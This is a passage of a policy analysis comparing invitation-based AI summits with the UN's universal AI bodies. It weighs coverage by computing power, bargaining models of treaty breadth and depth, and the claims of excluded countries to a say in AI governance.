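# Summits or the United Nations: coalition size and legitimacy in international AI governance

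## The two routes and how to compare them

International AI governance is the set of agreements, bodies and shared practices that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Older forums such as the G7 and the OECD take part, but since 2023 two newer efforts have competed for governments' attention. On the summit route, a host government invites selected states, companies and experts to a meeting and seeks agreement there. The first summit, hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park in November 2023, brought together 28 countries and the European Union. On the UN route, states work through bodies created by the United Nations General Assembly and open to all 193 member states.

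### Why states seek agreement at all

Harm from AI crosses borders. A developer in one country can offer a model online almost everywhere, and people in other countries can misuse it, for instance to write malicious code. A state with strict laws therefore remains exposed to systems developed under another state's laws. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Spain's representative made this point in a General Assembly debate in February 2026, saying that AI calls for frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

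Developers can also move. If one country requires costly safety tests and its neighbour does not, a company can train or release its model next door, and the first country loses the investment but still faces the risk. Governments that foresee this may keep their own rules weak. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU warned against such a race to the bottom in its statement at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), Robert Trager of Oxford University proposed a partial remedy at the Seoul summit in May 2024. He argued that requiring developers and the firms that supply their computing power to report internationally would let governments detect attempts to avoid domestic regulation.

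Companies' threat to move is limited because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) needs data centres that few countries have. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN estimate that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A company looking for lenient laws must find chips and electricity in the same place, so the relocation argument is probably stronger for smaller models, and for releasing finished models, than for training frontier ones.

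Many governments want an agreement to provide capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computing power and access to AI. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

### How the summit route works

The summits have no charter and no formal membership. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). For Bletchley, the British government invited ministers from 27 other countries and the EU, and on the second day it convened a smaller group of leaders to agree a separate statement. Seoul, which South Korea and the UK organised jointly, kept the same list. For Paris, organisers expected more than 90 countries.

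The summit's subject changes with the host. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Switzerland, the host for 2027, has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as its theme. Hosts also volunteer rather than rotate in a fixed order. In January 2026 the Swiss government offered Geneva and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

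Summits produce a declaration without a vote. Officials, including the "sherpas" who represent heads of government in the talks, prepare the text, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. The United States and the UK did not endorse the Paris text. Companies cannot sign the states' declaration, but they can make their own promises alongside it, as leading AI developers did at Seoul.

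The host pays most of the cost. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out any influence for sponsors over the agenda or the political results. The series has no permanent secretariat, so follow-up is weak, and whether anyone checks an earlier promise depends largely on the next host. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the structures were still informal and the secretariat still ad hoc after the New Delhi summit.

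### How the UN route works

The UN route has written rules, most of which the General Assembly set out in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. The resolution carried out a promise in the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. It created two bodies, neither of which may deal with military AI.

One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report on what research has found about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days.

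Every United Nations member state may attend the Global Dialogue, and no government controls the invitations. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They came from El Salvador and Estonia in 2026 and will come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea in 2027. The co-chairs choose the main topics, starting from seven areas that the Assembly listed, including safe systems, human rights, gaps in capacity and open-source software.

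Afterwards the co-chairs write a summary. Governments do not negotiate its wording, which avoids a drafting fight but also reduces the summary's political weight, according to *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society groups. The 2027 co-chairs have a harder job because they must consult governments and reach "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue continue.

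The Assembly gave neither body a new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and encouraged donations, provided that donors' contributions are made public. Staff come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's own office.

| | Summit route | UN route |
|---|---|---|
| Who invites | Host government | Open to all 193 member states |
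| Who sets the agenda | Host government | Two co-chairs, from areas the Assembly listed |
| Who decides, and how | Each government endorses the text or stays out | General Assembly, by consensus or by vote |
| What comes out | Declaration; separate company pledges | Resolutions; co-chairs' summary; Scientific Panel's report |
| Who pays | Host, sometimes with sponsors | Existing UN resources and donations |
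| Who follows up | Next host, if it chooses | UN staff; review of the Global Digital Compact |

### Non-binding texts, consensus and votes

Neither route has produced binding law on AI. The General Assembly can approve the UN's budget and set up bodies such as the Scientific Panel, but it can only recommend actions to states. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that, within the UN, only the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind states. Summit declarations are not legally binding either. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes states' commitments in the forums he compares, both restricted and universal, as soft law, which means a government that breaks one risks embarrassment rather than a court case. A treaty does bind the states that ratify it, and the Council of Europe has negotiated one on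 AI outside both routes.

The Assembly decides by vote or by consensus. Each state has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority of those voting yes or no, and a few, such as peace and security or the budget, need two-thirds. Under consensus, the president puts the text forward and the Assembly adopts it if no delegation asks for a vote. A government that dislikes parts of a text can still let it through and put its reservations on record, so consensus does not mean unanimity. According to an estimate in the UN's guide, the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus.

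Consensus gives every delegation bargaining power, because one formal objection is enough to end it. A government can therefore agree not to object in exchange for changes to the wording. The United Nations' *Action Phase* likens this power to a veto, but in the Assembly the other states can call a vote and win it, and may then take back their concessions.

The General Assembly has already used both consensus and a recorded vote on AI. It adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025. Less than six months later, when the Secretary-General's list of members for the Scientific Panel came up for approval, the United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and two states abstaining; 72 members recorded no position. The objection did not stop the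 Panel, but a majority cannot make the losing side cooperate. That is a good reason to keep seeking consensus when a text depends on voluntary compliance.

### Dates and places

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the Seoul summit to 21–22 May 2024 and the Paris summit to 10–11 February 2025. India scheduled the New Delhi summit for 16–20 February 2026, according to The Week's *Switzerland to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces the fifth summit for 21–22 June 2027 in Geneva.

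On the UN route, the Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. In 2024 the General Assembly, meeting in New York, adopted a US-promoted resolution on AI on 21 March, a China-promoted one on 1 July and the Global Digital Compact on 22 September. Also in New York, it adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 and appointed the Scientific Panel on 12 February 2026. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, in the exhibition centre that will house the 2027 summit, and it meets next in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

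### What to compare

Breadth is the number of states that take part in an agreement. Political scientists call a forum minilateral if it involves a small group of states chosen for their power, capability or shared views, and universal if it is open to every state on equal formal terms. The UN route is universal. The summit route was close to minilateral at first, but a host can invite as many governments as it likes, and a meeting of 90 countries is too large to be minilateral.

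Coverage is the share of the activity to be governed, here frontier AI development, that falls under the participating states. A broader agreement can have less coverage. If computing power is a fair stand-in for frontier development, an agreement between the United States and China alone would have a breadth of two and a coverage of about nine-tenths, while an agreement among the other 191 UN members would cover the remaining tenth.

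Depth is how much an agreement requires states to do beyond what they would have done anyway, so measuring it requires estimating what each government would have done without the agreement. Strong wording is poor evidence of depth, since even a firm promise to test advanced models is shallow if every signatory had already decided to test them.

Speed can mean the time taken to agree on a text or the time until a government or developer changes what it does, and a forum that is fast by one measure may be slow by the other. Durability is whether a body, its purpose and its commitments survive changes of host, government and political mood. These do not always survive together, since a series of meetings can continue after its original purpose is gone.

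Legitimacy is the hardest of these terms to define. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane separated two senses of it. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which for them includes making rules and using penalties or rewards to secure compliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if it is widely believed to have that right. An institution can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Surveys and diplomatic statements are evidence only of the sociological kind. Velasco and colleagues also mostly mean this kind when they define the legitimacy of the summits as "broadly recognized fairness, representativeness, and authority".

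Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who wrote about the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy, having a say in decisions and getting good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third between them, the fairness of the procedure. Governments and campaigners appeal to all three. In the February 2026 debate on the Scientific Panel, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked that this bloc of developing countries be fairly included in shaping AI governance, which is a demand for a say. The British representative raised procedure, asking the Panel to agree on how it would use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish those rules. Global Partners Digital, which encourages civil society groups to take part in the UN process, appeals to results when it calls for "meaningful impact rather than process for its own sake". A government left out of a small forum might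 accept that the forum gets results and still reject its rules because it had no say in them.

### The supposed trade-off

A small group of states can agree on more, and sooner, but the states outside it have less reason to accept its decisions. A universal body can claim to act for everyone, but it has to find wording that nearly everyone will accept, which tends to take longer and result in agreements that require little of states.

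Some accept this trade-off and prefer a small group of capable states. Others think those excluded have the stronger claim and prefer the United Nations. Still others would start with a small group and add members later, and some doubt that the choice of forum matters much compared with what the United States and China are willing to do.

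## The case for a small group of capable states

Only a few countries can build frontier AI, and supporters of a small group want those countries to settle the main rules among themselves. Political scientists made a similar case about climate change after two decades of UN talks failed to stop emissions rising. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, identified three arguments in their proposals for "climate clubs": a small group bargains more easily, it can reserve some benefits for its members, and it can give great powers a role that matches their weight. Falkner thought such clubs useful but doubted that they could win over powers unwilling to bear the costs.

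### Who argues for it now

On 17 June 2026, at their summit in Évian, France, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that the world needed an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" (Newsday, 2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asking for a standards body that the United States would lead in close cooperation with other democracies. Anonymous sources told CNBC that Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a US-led coalition, and that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had agreed that the United States could lead one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and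 to exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, also wanted democracies to work together, partly out of worry about the United States. Days earlier, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, a step Macron called "strictly nationalist". The lunch produced no binding commitments. Tanner and colleagues add that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme under which developers report on how they manage risk.

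Some of the G7's advisers had asked for more in *Reducing global imbalances in AI*, a paper published in February 2026 by T7, the G7's network of think tanks. It proposes that like-minded economies develop, evaluate and govern advanced models together.

Britain prefers the G20, whose members include China and Russia as well as the G7 countries. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China made it an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

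- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government has prioritised international agreement over a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

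Amodei's coalition would leave China out, while Burnham's compact would need China to sign. How much this difference matters depends on how much frontier AI each country has.

### How much a few states would cover

The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China about 15%. By this measure, an agreement signed by every country except the United States would cover at most about 25% of frontier development, and one signed by every country except China would cover at most about 85%. An agreement between only the United States and China would cover about 90%.

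Moisés Naím, a writer on international affairs whom Falkner cites, argued that negotiators should look for a "magic number", the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change, he put it at about 20 countries, which produced between 75% and 80% of emissions. By the same measure, just two countries account for an even larger share of AI. On numbers alone, the case for a small group is therefore stronger for AI than for climate change.

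The measure has several faults. The first is that researchers can see only a small part of the world's hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives almost the same national shares for May 2025, but Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate in *GPU Clusters* that its dataset captures only 10–20% of global cluster performance. They consider the distribution broadly representative but warn that national shares may change dramatically. If China has more unreported clusters than the sample suggests, a pact without China covers less than 85% of the total.

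The shares also assign each cluster to the country where it is located, regardless of who owns it. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. American companies build data centres abroad, so a US rule that bound the owners would cover some clusters counted under other countries.

A pact that left out China would lose more than twice as much coverage if we count notable AI models instead of chips. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Scientific Panel. By that count, a pact without China would cover at most 67% and a pact without the United States at most 45%, while the two countries together account for 88%. This measure is also flawed, because many notable models are well short of the frontier.

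Some countries matter for reasons that neither count measures. At several steps in the supply chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture the chips. An agreement that restricted who may buy such chips would need the Dutch government far more than its share of computing power suggests. An agreement that covered the development of AI models would also not necessarily cover their use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, people anywhere can run and alter the model, and the developer can no longer monitor or stop them.

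### Easier bargaining

Small groups find it easier to reach agreement, and one reason is that they contain fewer pairs of governments that may have a dispute to settle or a favour to trade. Seven governments form 21 pairs, while 193 form 18,528. Another reason, according to Falkner, is that negotiators behind closed doors have less cause to perform for the public at home and more chance to build trust. Talks on AI also need privacy for a practical reason, since it is dangerous to publish a detailed discussion of how a model could help someone make a weapon.

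Supporters of climate clubs point to the Copenhagen conference of 2009. Two weeks of talks among all parties failed to produce a treaty. At the end, leaders of the most important emitting countries, including the United States, China and India, met informally and agreed on the Copenhagen Accord, a short political statement that later became part of the UN's climate agreements. But, as Falkner points out, they succeeded because they avoided the hardest issue, which was how to divide emissions cuts among themselves.

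### Five states and one rule

A larger membership can weaken an agreement. Suppose five states are negotiating how strictly to test AI models before release. They would accept a strictness of at most 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 respectively, where 0 means no agreed tests. If one rule must apply to every member, and no state can be made to accept a stricter rule than it is willing to, the least willing member sets the rule. In the table, the states join one at a time, starting with the most willing.

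| Members | Uniform rule | Total strictness, uniform rule | Total strictness, each state at its own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 28 |

Under the uniform rule, an agreement among three states achieves the most. Adding a fourth state contributes 3 but takes another 3 from each of the first three, and adding a fifth reduces the total to 5. Anyone who expects a uniform rule therefore has good reason to limit the group to three.

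The last column gives the reply of the political scientist Michael Gilligan. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), he traced the trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Earlier models had built in this assumption. In one, members voted and the median member's preference became the rule for all; in another, a dominant state asked every member for the same percentage of national income. With differentiated commitments, which vary by state within one agreement, a reluctant state can promise a little while the others go on promising a lot, so the total promised never falls as members join.

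Gilligan's own model is about pollution and goes further than this example. Each state *i* has a level of pollution *zᵢ* that it would choose if left alone, and it picks an actual level *xᵢ*. Its welfare is

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ²

so it loses by moving away from its preferred level, and it loses from every other state's pollution. Ideally it would carry on as before while everyone else stopped.

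The states bargain in rounds. In each round, a state chosen at random proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, a new round begins. If all accept, the treaty takes effect. Members may then cheat, and the others respond by returning to their old levels of pollution for a fixed period. The proposer must therefore offer each invited state terms that make signing better than waiting for the next proposal and complying better than cheating.

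Gilligan proved that the proposer will invite every relevant state, and that admitting another state never loosens the limits on those already invited, though the proposer may loosen its own. When a new member cuts its pollution, everyone else gains, so the other members would accept tighter limits than before rather than have no treaty. The proposer therefore asks them for larger cuts.

In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each pollute at a level of 1 without a treaty and a fifth would pollute at 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to 2.18. A treaty among only the first four reduces it to 3.47, including the outsider's 2. Three of the first four also cut their pollution further in the larger treaty, to 0.11 each instead of 0.33.

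Gilligan acknowledges that the model makes a strong assumption, which is that if one invited state refuses, the others cannot go ahead. Under that rule, no state gains by staying out. In practice, most treaties take effect without every invited state. The fifth state's loss is 0.74 inside the five-member treaty but only 0.55 outside the four-member one, so it would rather stay out if the others could proceed without it. The model also assumes that members notice cheating, which seems more plausible for smoke emissions than for an unreleased AI model. Differentiated commitments can accommodate a reluctant state that has joined, but they do not give it a reason to join.

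Two earlier treaties give Gilligan's argument some support. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did not hold all its members to the same level. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty that supporters of clubs often cite, is the best-known successful club, and it was not very exclusive. It had only 23 founding members, but those were about 60% of the market economies of the time, and no core member kept a state out for being too protectionist. India, one of the most protectionist states in the world, was among the early members.

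Some agreements need a single rule for all members. Gilligan's examples are a shared currency and policies that are worth more to each member when the others adopt them too. Common standards for testing AI are partly like this. Amodei urged the leaders at Évian to "resist the temptation to splinter". A developer gains little from an agreement if it has to run a different test in every country, so a small group has an advantage in writing the test. Governments could still differ over what a developer must do when a model fails the test, and a larger membership does no harm on that question.

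### The least careful developer

The totals in the table assume that strictness adds up across countries, as cuts in pollution do, but AI safety may not work that way. If one developer releases a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, careful testing by every other developer does not undo the damage. In the extreme case, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, so the lowest strictness anywhere matters rather than the total.

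If the same five states all have frontier developers and a state outside the agreement does no testing, the lowest strictness in the world stays at 0 unless all five join. It is 0 under the uniform agreement among three states, which has the best total in its column, 18, and under the agreement among four states at their own levels, which has a total of 27. An agreement of all five raises the minimum to 1, whether the total is 5 or 28.

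Now suppose that only the three most willing states have frontier developers. An agreement among those three raises the minimum to 6. Admitting the other two under a uniform rule would lower it to 1, while admitting them at their own levels would leave it at 6. The argument for exclusion is strongest when the capable states are also the willing ones and one rule must apply to all. If a capable state is reluctant, leaving it out improves the agreement on paper but does not change what the most dangerous developer does. This is a serious problem for any coalition that excludes China, and it would be just as serious for one that the United States refused to join.

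### Benefits for members only

Supporters of clubs propose attracting reluctant states with a club benefit, an advantage that only members receive. GATT members, for example, received lower tariffs, access to one another's markets and a way to settle disputes. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 161 members by April 2015. A club of this kind can start without reluctant states, give outsiders a reason to join later, and suspend members that cheat.

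Climate clubs have trouble finding a benefit they can reserve for members, because they cannot shut any country out of a stable climate. Their supporters have had to add other incentives, such as finance, technology or the threat of tariffs. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that a 2% tariff on all imports from non-members would be enough to persuade countries to join. Falkner was sceptical. When the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, the United States, China and India fought the plan. Nobody challenged the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, but all the major economies had already accepted that treaty.

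Access to AI is a more promising benefit, because a developer can refuse customers in a particular country and a government can refuse to export chips. After the Évian lunch, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described common standards as a path "helping to ensure ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). In Gilligan's numerical example, the reluctant state would gain 0.19 by staying outside the treaty, so access worth more than 0.19 would bring it in if the treaty's terms stayed the same.

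Some states also want the benefits that such a group could offer. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Tanner and colleagues report from a closed discussion in July that many signatories wanted reassurance about continued access to American frontier models. Several participants asked what the initiative had to offer, since it had no public plan.

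A small group can impose its standards even on countries that never joined. Tom Wheeler, in the Brookings commentary, gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Those standards are officially voluntary but compulsory in practice, because a country that doesn't meet them risks being blacklisted, which damages its standing in financial markets. If access to chips and models came to matter as much as access to banks, an AI standards body could have similar power.

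Offering access, however, mainly attracts countries without frontier models of their own, which together hold only about a tenth of the computing power. The United States and China already build their own models. A club could therefore grow from seven members to seventy while covering little more of the computing power. The United States also controls whether other members get access. After it cut off foreign users in June, Macron said that France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed, and some firms have turned to Chinese models where American ones are harder to get or too expensive. Each time the United States withholds access for its own reasons, other countries have less reason to join a club it leads.

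### A place for the great powers

The United States has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as a country with no large data centres, and it could not stop the appointment of the Scientific Panel. Supporters of a small forum think that a country in this position will not hand real decisions to the UN, however fair the procedure, but might accept obligations in a body where it has more influence. In return for that influence, the great powers would acknowledge a special responsibility for the problem. Falkner quotes the political scientist Martha Finnemore, who argued that multilateral rules must "accommodate power" and still be acceptable to everyone else.

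Robyn Eckersley, another political scientist, proposed a version for climate change: a Climate Council of 8 to 23 members, drawn from the most capable, most responsible and most vulnerable countries. The council would negotiate a deal, then take it to all the parties to the UN climate convention. A two-track AI summit, with a small group working inside a larger meeting, would follow the same idea.

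Falkner argued that giving vulnerable countries seats would bring in the disputes that blocked the larger talks, while leaving them out would give the other countries little reason to approve the result. He also argued that the great powers wanted the freedom to set their own targets, which the UN talks could give them as easily as a small council could. The UN was already starting to allow this through voluntary pledges before the Paris climate conference of 2015.

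### Why companies get a seat

Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. The Scientific Panel notes that firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when and to whom to release a model. Government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share. Governments in climate talks know roughly what their power stations emit, but a meeting of capable states on AI would lack the people who know what the next models can do unless developers attended. The argument for inviting only those who matter therefore extends to companies. Some climate proposals had already included corporations for the same reason.

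Companies can also make their own promises. Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, argued before the Paris summit of February 2025 that the safety commitments developers made at Seoul could not have come from a venue centred on states, such as the G7 or the G20. The G7 summit at Évian has since complicated this claim, because it included executives, though they made no binding commitments. The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva also included companies, so small forums are not unique in this, although a few executives meeting with leaders have more influence than one delegation among hundreds.

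That influence is also the main objection. Axios' *New global order* (2026) describes the executives at Évian as the leaders' peers. Developers reasonably want one set of rules across many markets, but the rules that suit them best would cover technical tests and not their conduct. Companies already design most of the methods for evaluating their own models. Wheeler would accept their offer of a standards body only if governments and civil society take part and somebody enforces the results.

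Few supporters of a seat for companies would give them a vote. Velasco wanted governments to keep the final decision. Altman told the leaders at Évian not to leave safety to firms like OpenAI, and Burnham has said that governments must take the biggest decisions on AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). A seat without a vote gives governments most of the information and leaves companies free to leave.

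### Why a smaller group may still fail

Falkner concluded that clubs were unlikely to overcome the structural barriers to an ambitious climate agreement. In his view, the major powers wanted different things, each gained by leaving the cost to others, and strong action had too little support at home. Negotiating in a smaller group removes none of these barriers. Clubs could help powers talk to one another, and could help countries that already agreed to go further together. GATT had done more because its members were sharing out gains from trade, while climate negotiators were sharing out costs.

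AI safety resembles trade in some ways and climate in others. Governments gain from warning one another about a model that can break into power grids, and companies gain from passing one test instead of ten. A small group of capable states could probably make a lot of progress here. Delaying a powerful model is different, because a country that waits may fall behind a rival that does not. On that issue, the United States and China look more like the big emitters in the climate talks than like GATT's founders.

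In September 2026 all G20 members, including China and Russia, backed an American text on AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The text favours existing regulators over new ones, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that major differences over oversight and safety remained. The accord covers at least 90% of frontier development, measured by computing power, but it has very little depth, since it mostly asks governments not to create new regulators, which many had no plans to do. Having too many members cannot explain this, because Naím recommended a group of about twenty.

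Less than three months later Burnham asked the same governments to let independent experts check what developers are doing. Donald Trump has acknowledged some of the risks of AI, which helps Burnham, though Trump has also called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". The AI Security Institute also has expertise that other governments want, but Burnham has offered it to other countries in general, so it gives none of them a reason to sign. If the United States or China objects to independent checks, Britain can soften the text until both accept it, or go ahead without the country that objects. The compact would then cover at most 25% of the computing power without the United States, or 85% without China.

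## The case for the United Nations

A pact between the United States and China would cover about 90% of frontier development by computing power, but the two countries have little more than a fifth of the world's people. Supporters of the UN route believe that the other governments are entitled to help write the rules. They also predict that states left out will have little reason to comply and will build rival bodies, and that some will acquire the technology anyway. The argument from entitlement would not be affected if these predictions turned out to be wrong and a small group governed AI well.

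### A say for those affected

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sumaya Nur Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* put all four arguments to policymakers in rich countries. The moral argument is that governments should have a say in designing the rules because AI systems can harm their countries even when they had no influence over the release. People anywhere can use a system that is capable of spreading misinformation, and biased outputs, lost jobs and safety failures also cross borders. This is a claim about normative legitimacy, so evidence that people accept their exclusion would not refute it.

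Giving more governments a say would probably change what they discuss. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, treats environmental damage as a main category of risk, including electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies. It also lists the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity. The researcher Chinasa Okolo and the Nigerian lawyer Mubarak Raji connect the environmental category to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil spills. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) also argues that governments gain little from observing or from being invited to sign a finished text, and need to help write the rules from the start.

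A large summit can still leave gaps in representation. India presented its 2026 summit as a chance to put the Global South at the centre, but Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, found such a gap there and asked that African voices have influence as well as a hearing. Diplomats who met in New York the same month as the summit described the UN as the only forum where all countries have an equal seat, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Britain, which had started the summit series, co-hosted the New York meeting with Kenya and South Korea.

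### Seven initiatives and 118 absent countries

The best-known figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body chose seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and checked which countries had endorsed each one. The seven were the OECD's AI principles and the G20's (both 2019), the Council of Europe group that drafted its AI treaty (2022–24), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

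Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives and 118 had joined none. The absentees were very unevenly distributed across the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
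| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The choice of initiatives explains part of the result. One was a G7 statement, so only the seven G7 members could have joined them all, and all seven did. The figure of 118 would be the same without that statement, but it depends on leaving out the UN's own initiatives. The advisory body excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to almost every country. It also excluded regional initiatives, and did not count a country as a participant merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union.

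The count is also two years old and predates the much larger Paris summit. In January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij nevertheless wrote in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that 118 countries "remain excluded" from international initiatives. The figures do show that, by mid-2024, most of Africa, Asia and Latin America had endorsed none of the best-known agreements made outside the UN.

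The advisory body thought some selectivity was understandable early on, when governments were still experimenting. But it complained that the leading forums had neglected subjects important to the regions absent from them, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. The UN's new bodies can take up the first two but not the third.

### Reasons to comply

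A government that had no part in making a rule may see no reason to follow it. Adan argues for including such governments early because officials who feel valued at the start are more likely to stay committed, and because they can object to a feature of the agreement before it becomes too hard to change. A text that treats the spread of AI mainly as a danger, for instance, could look to a poor country like an attempt to hold back its economy.

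The advisory body makes a stronger claim about "red lines", absolute prohibitions comparable to a ban on human cloning. It holds that states could enforce them only if the whole world accepted the norm and somebody monitored compliance. That seems right for a prohibition that one country could defeat by hosting the forbidden work, but less so for a rule that a few chip suppliers could enforce by refusing to sell.

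Adan's historical examples are weaker than the reasoning. Adan suggests that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD members negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement both faltered because they excluded most countries and so created mistrust. But France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012, so opposition inside the rich countries was a large part of why they faltered.

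Taking part in negotiations does not guarantee that a country will accept the result. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but according to Okolo and Raji, none of them had signed it by July 2025, ten months after it opened for signature. Only 16 countries had signed by then, so this may reflect slow procedure more than rejection. Countries also sometimes adopt rules they did not write. Adan acknowledges that many governments copied the EU's data protection law, and that a plan for a minimum corporate tax spread from the OECD and the G20 to more than 130 countries.

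### Rival bodies

States left out of one forum can join or create another. In 2023 Adan warned that Western countries would leave a vacuum for China to fill, and pointed to a new AI study group within BRICS, then a bloc of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. China has since promoted its own AI organisation.

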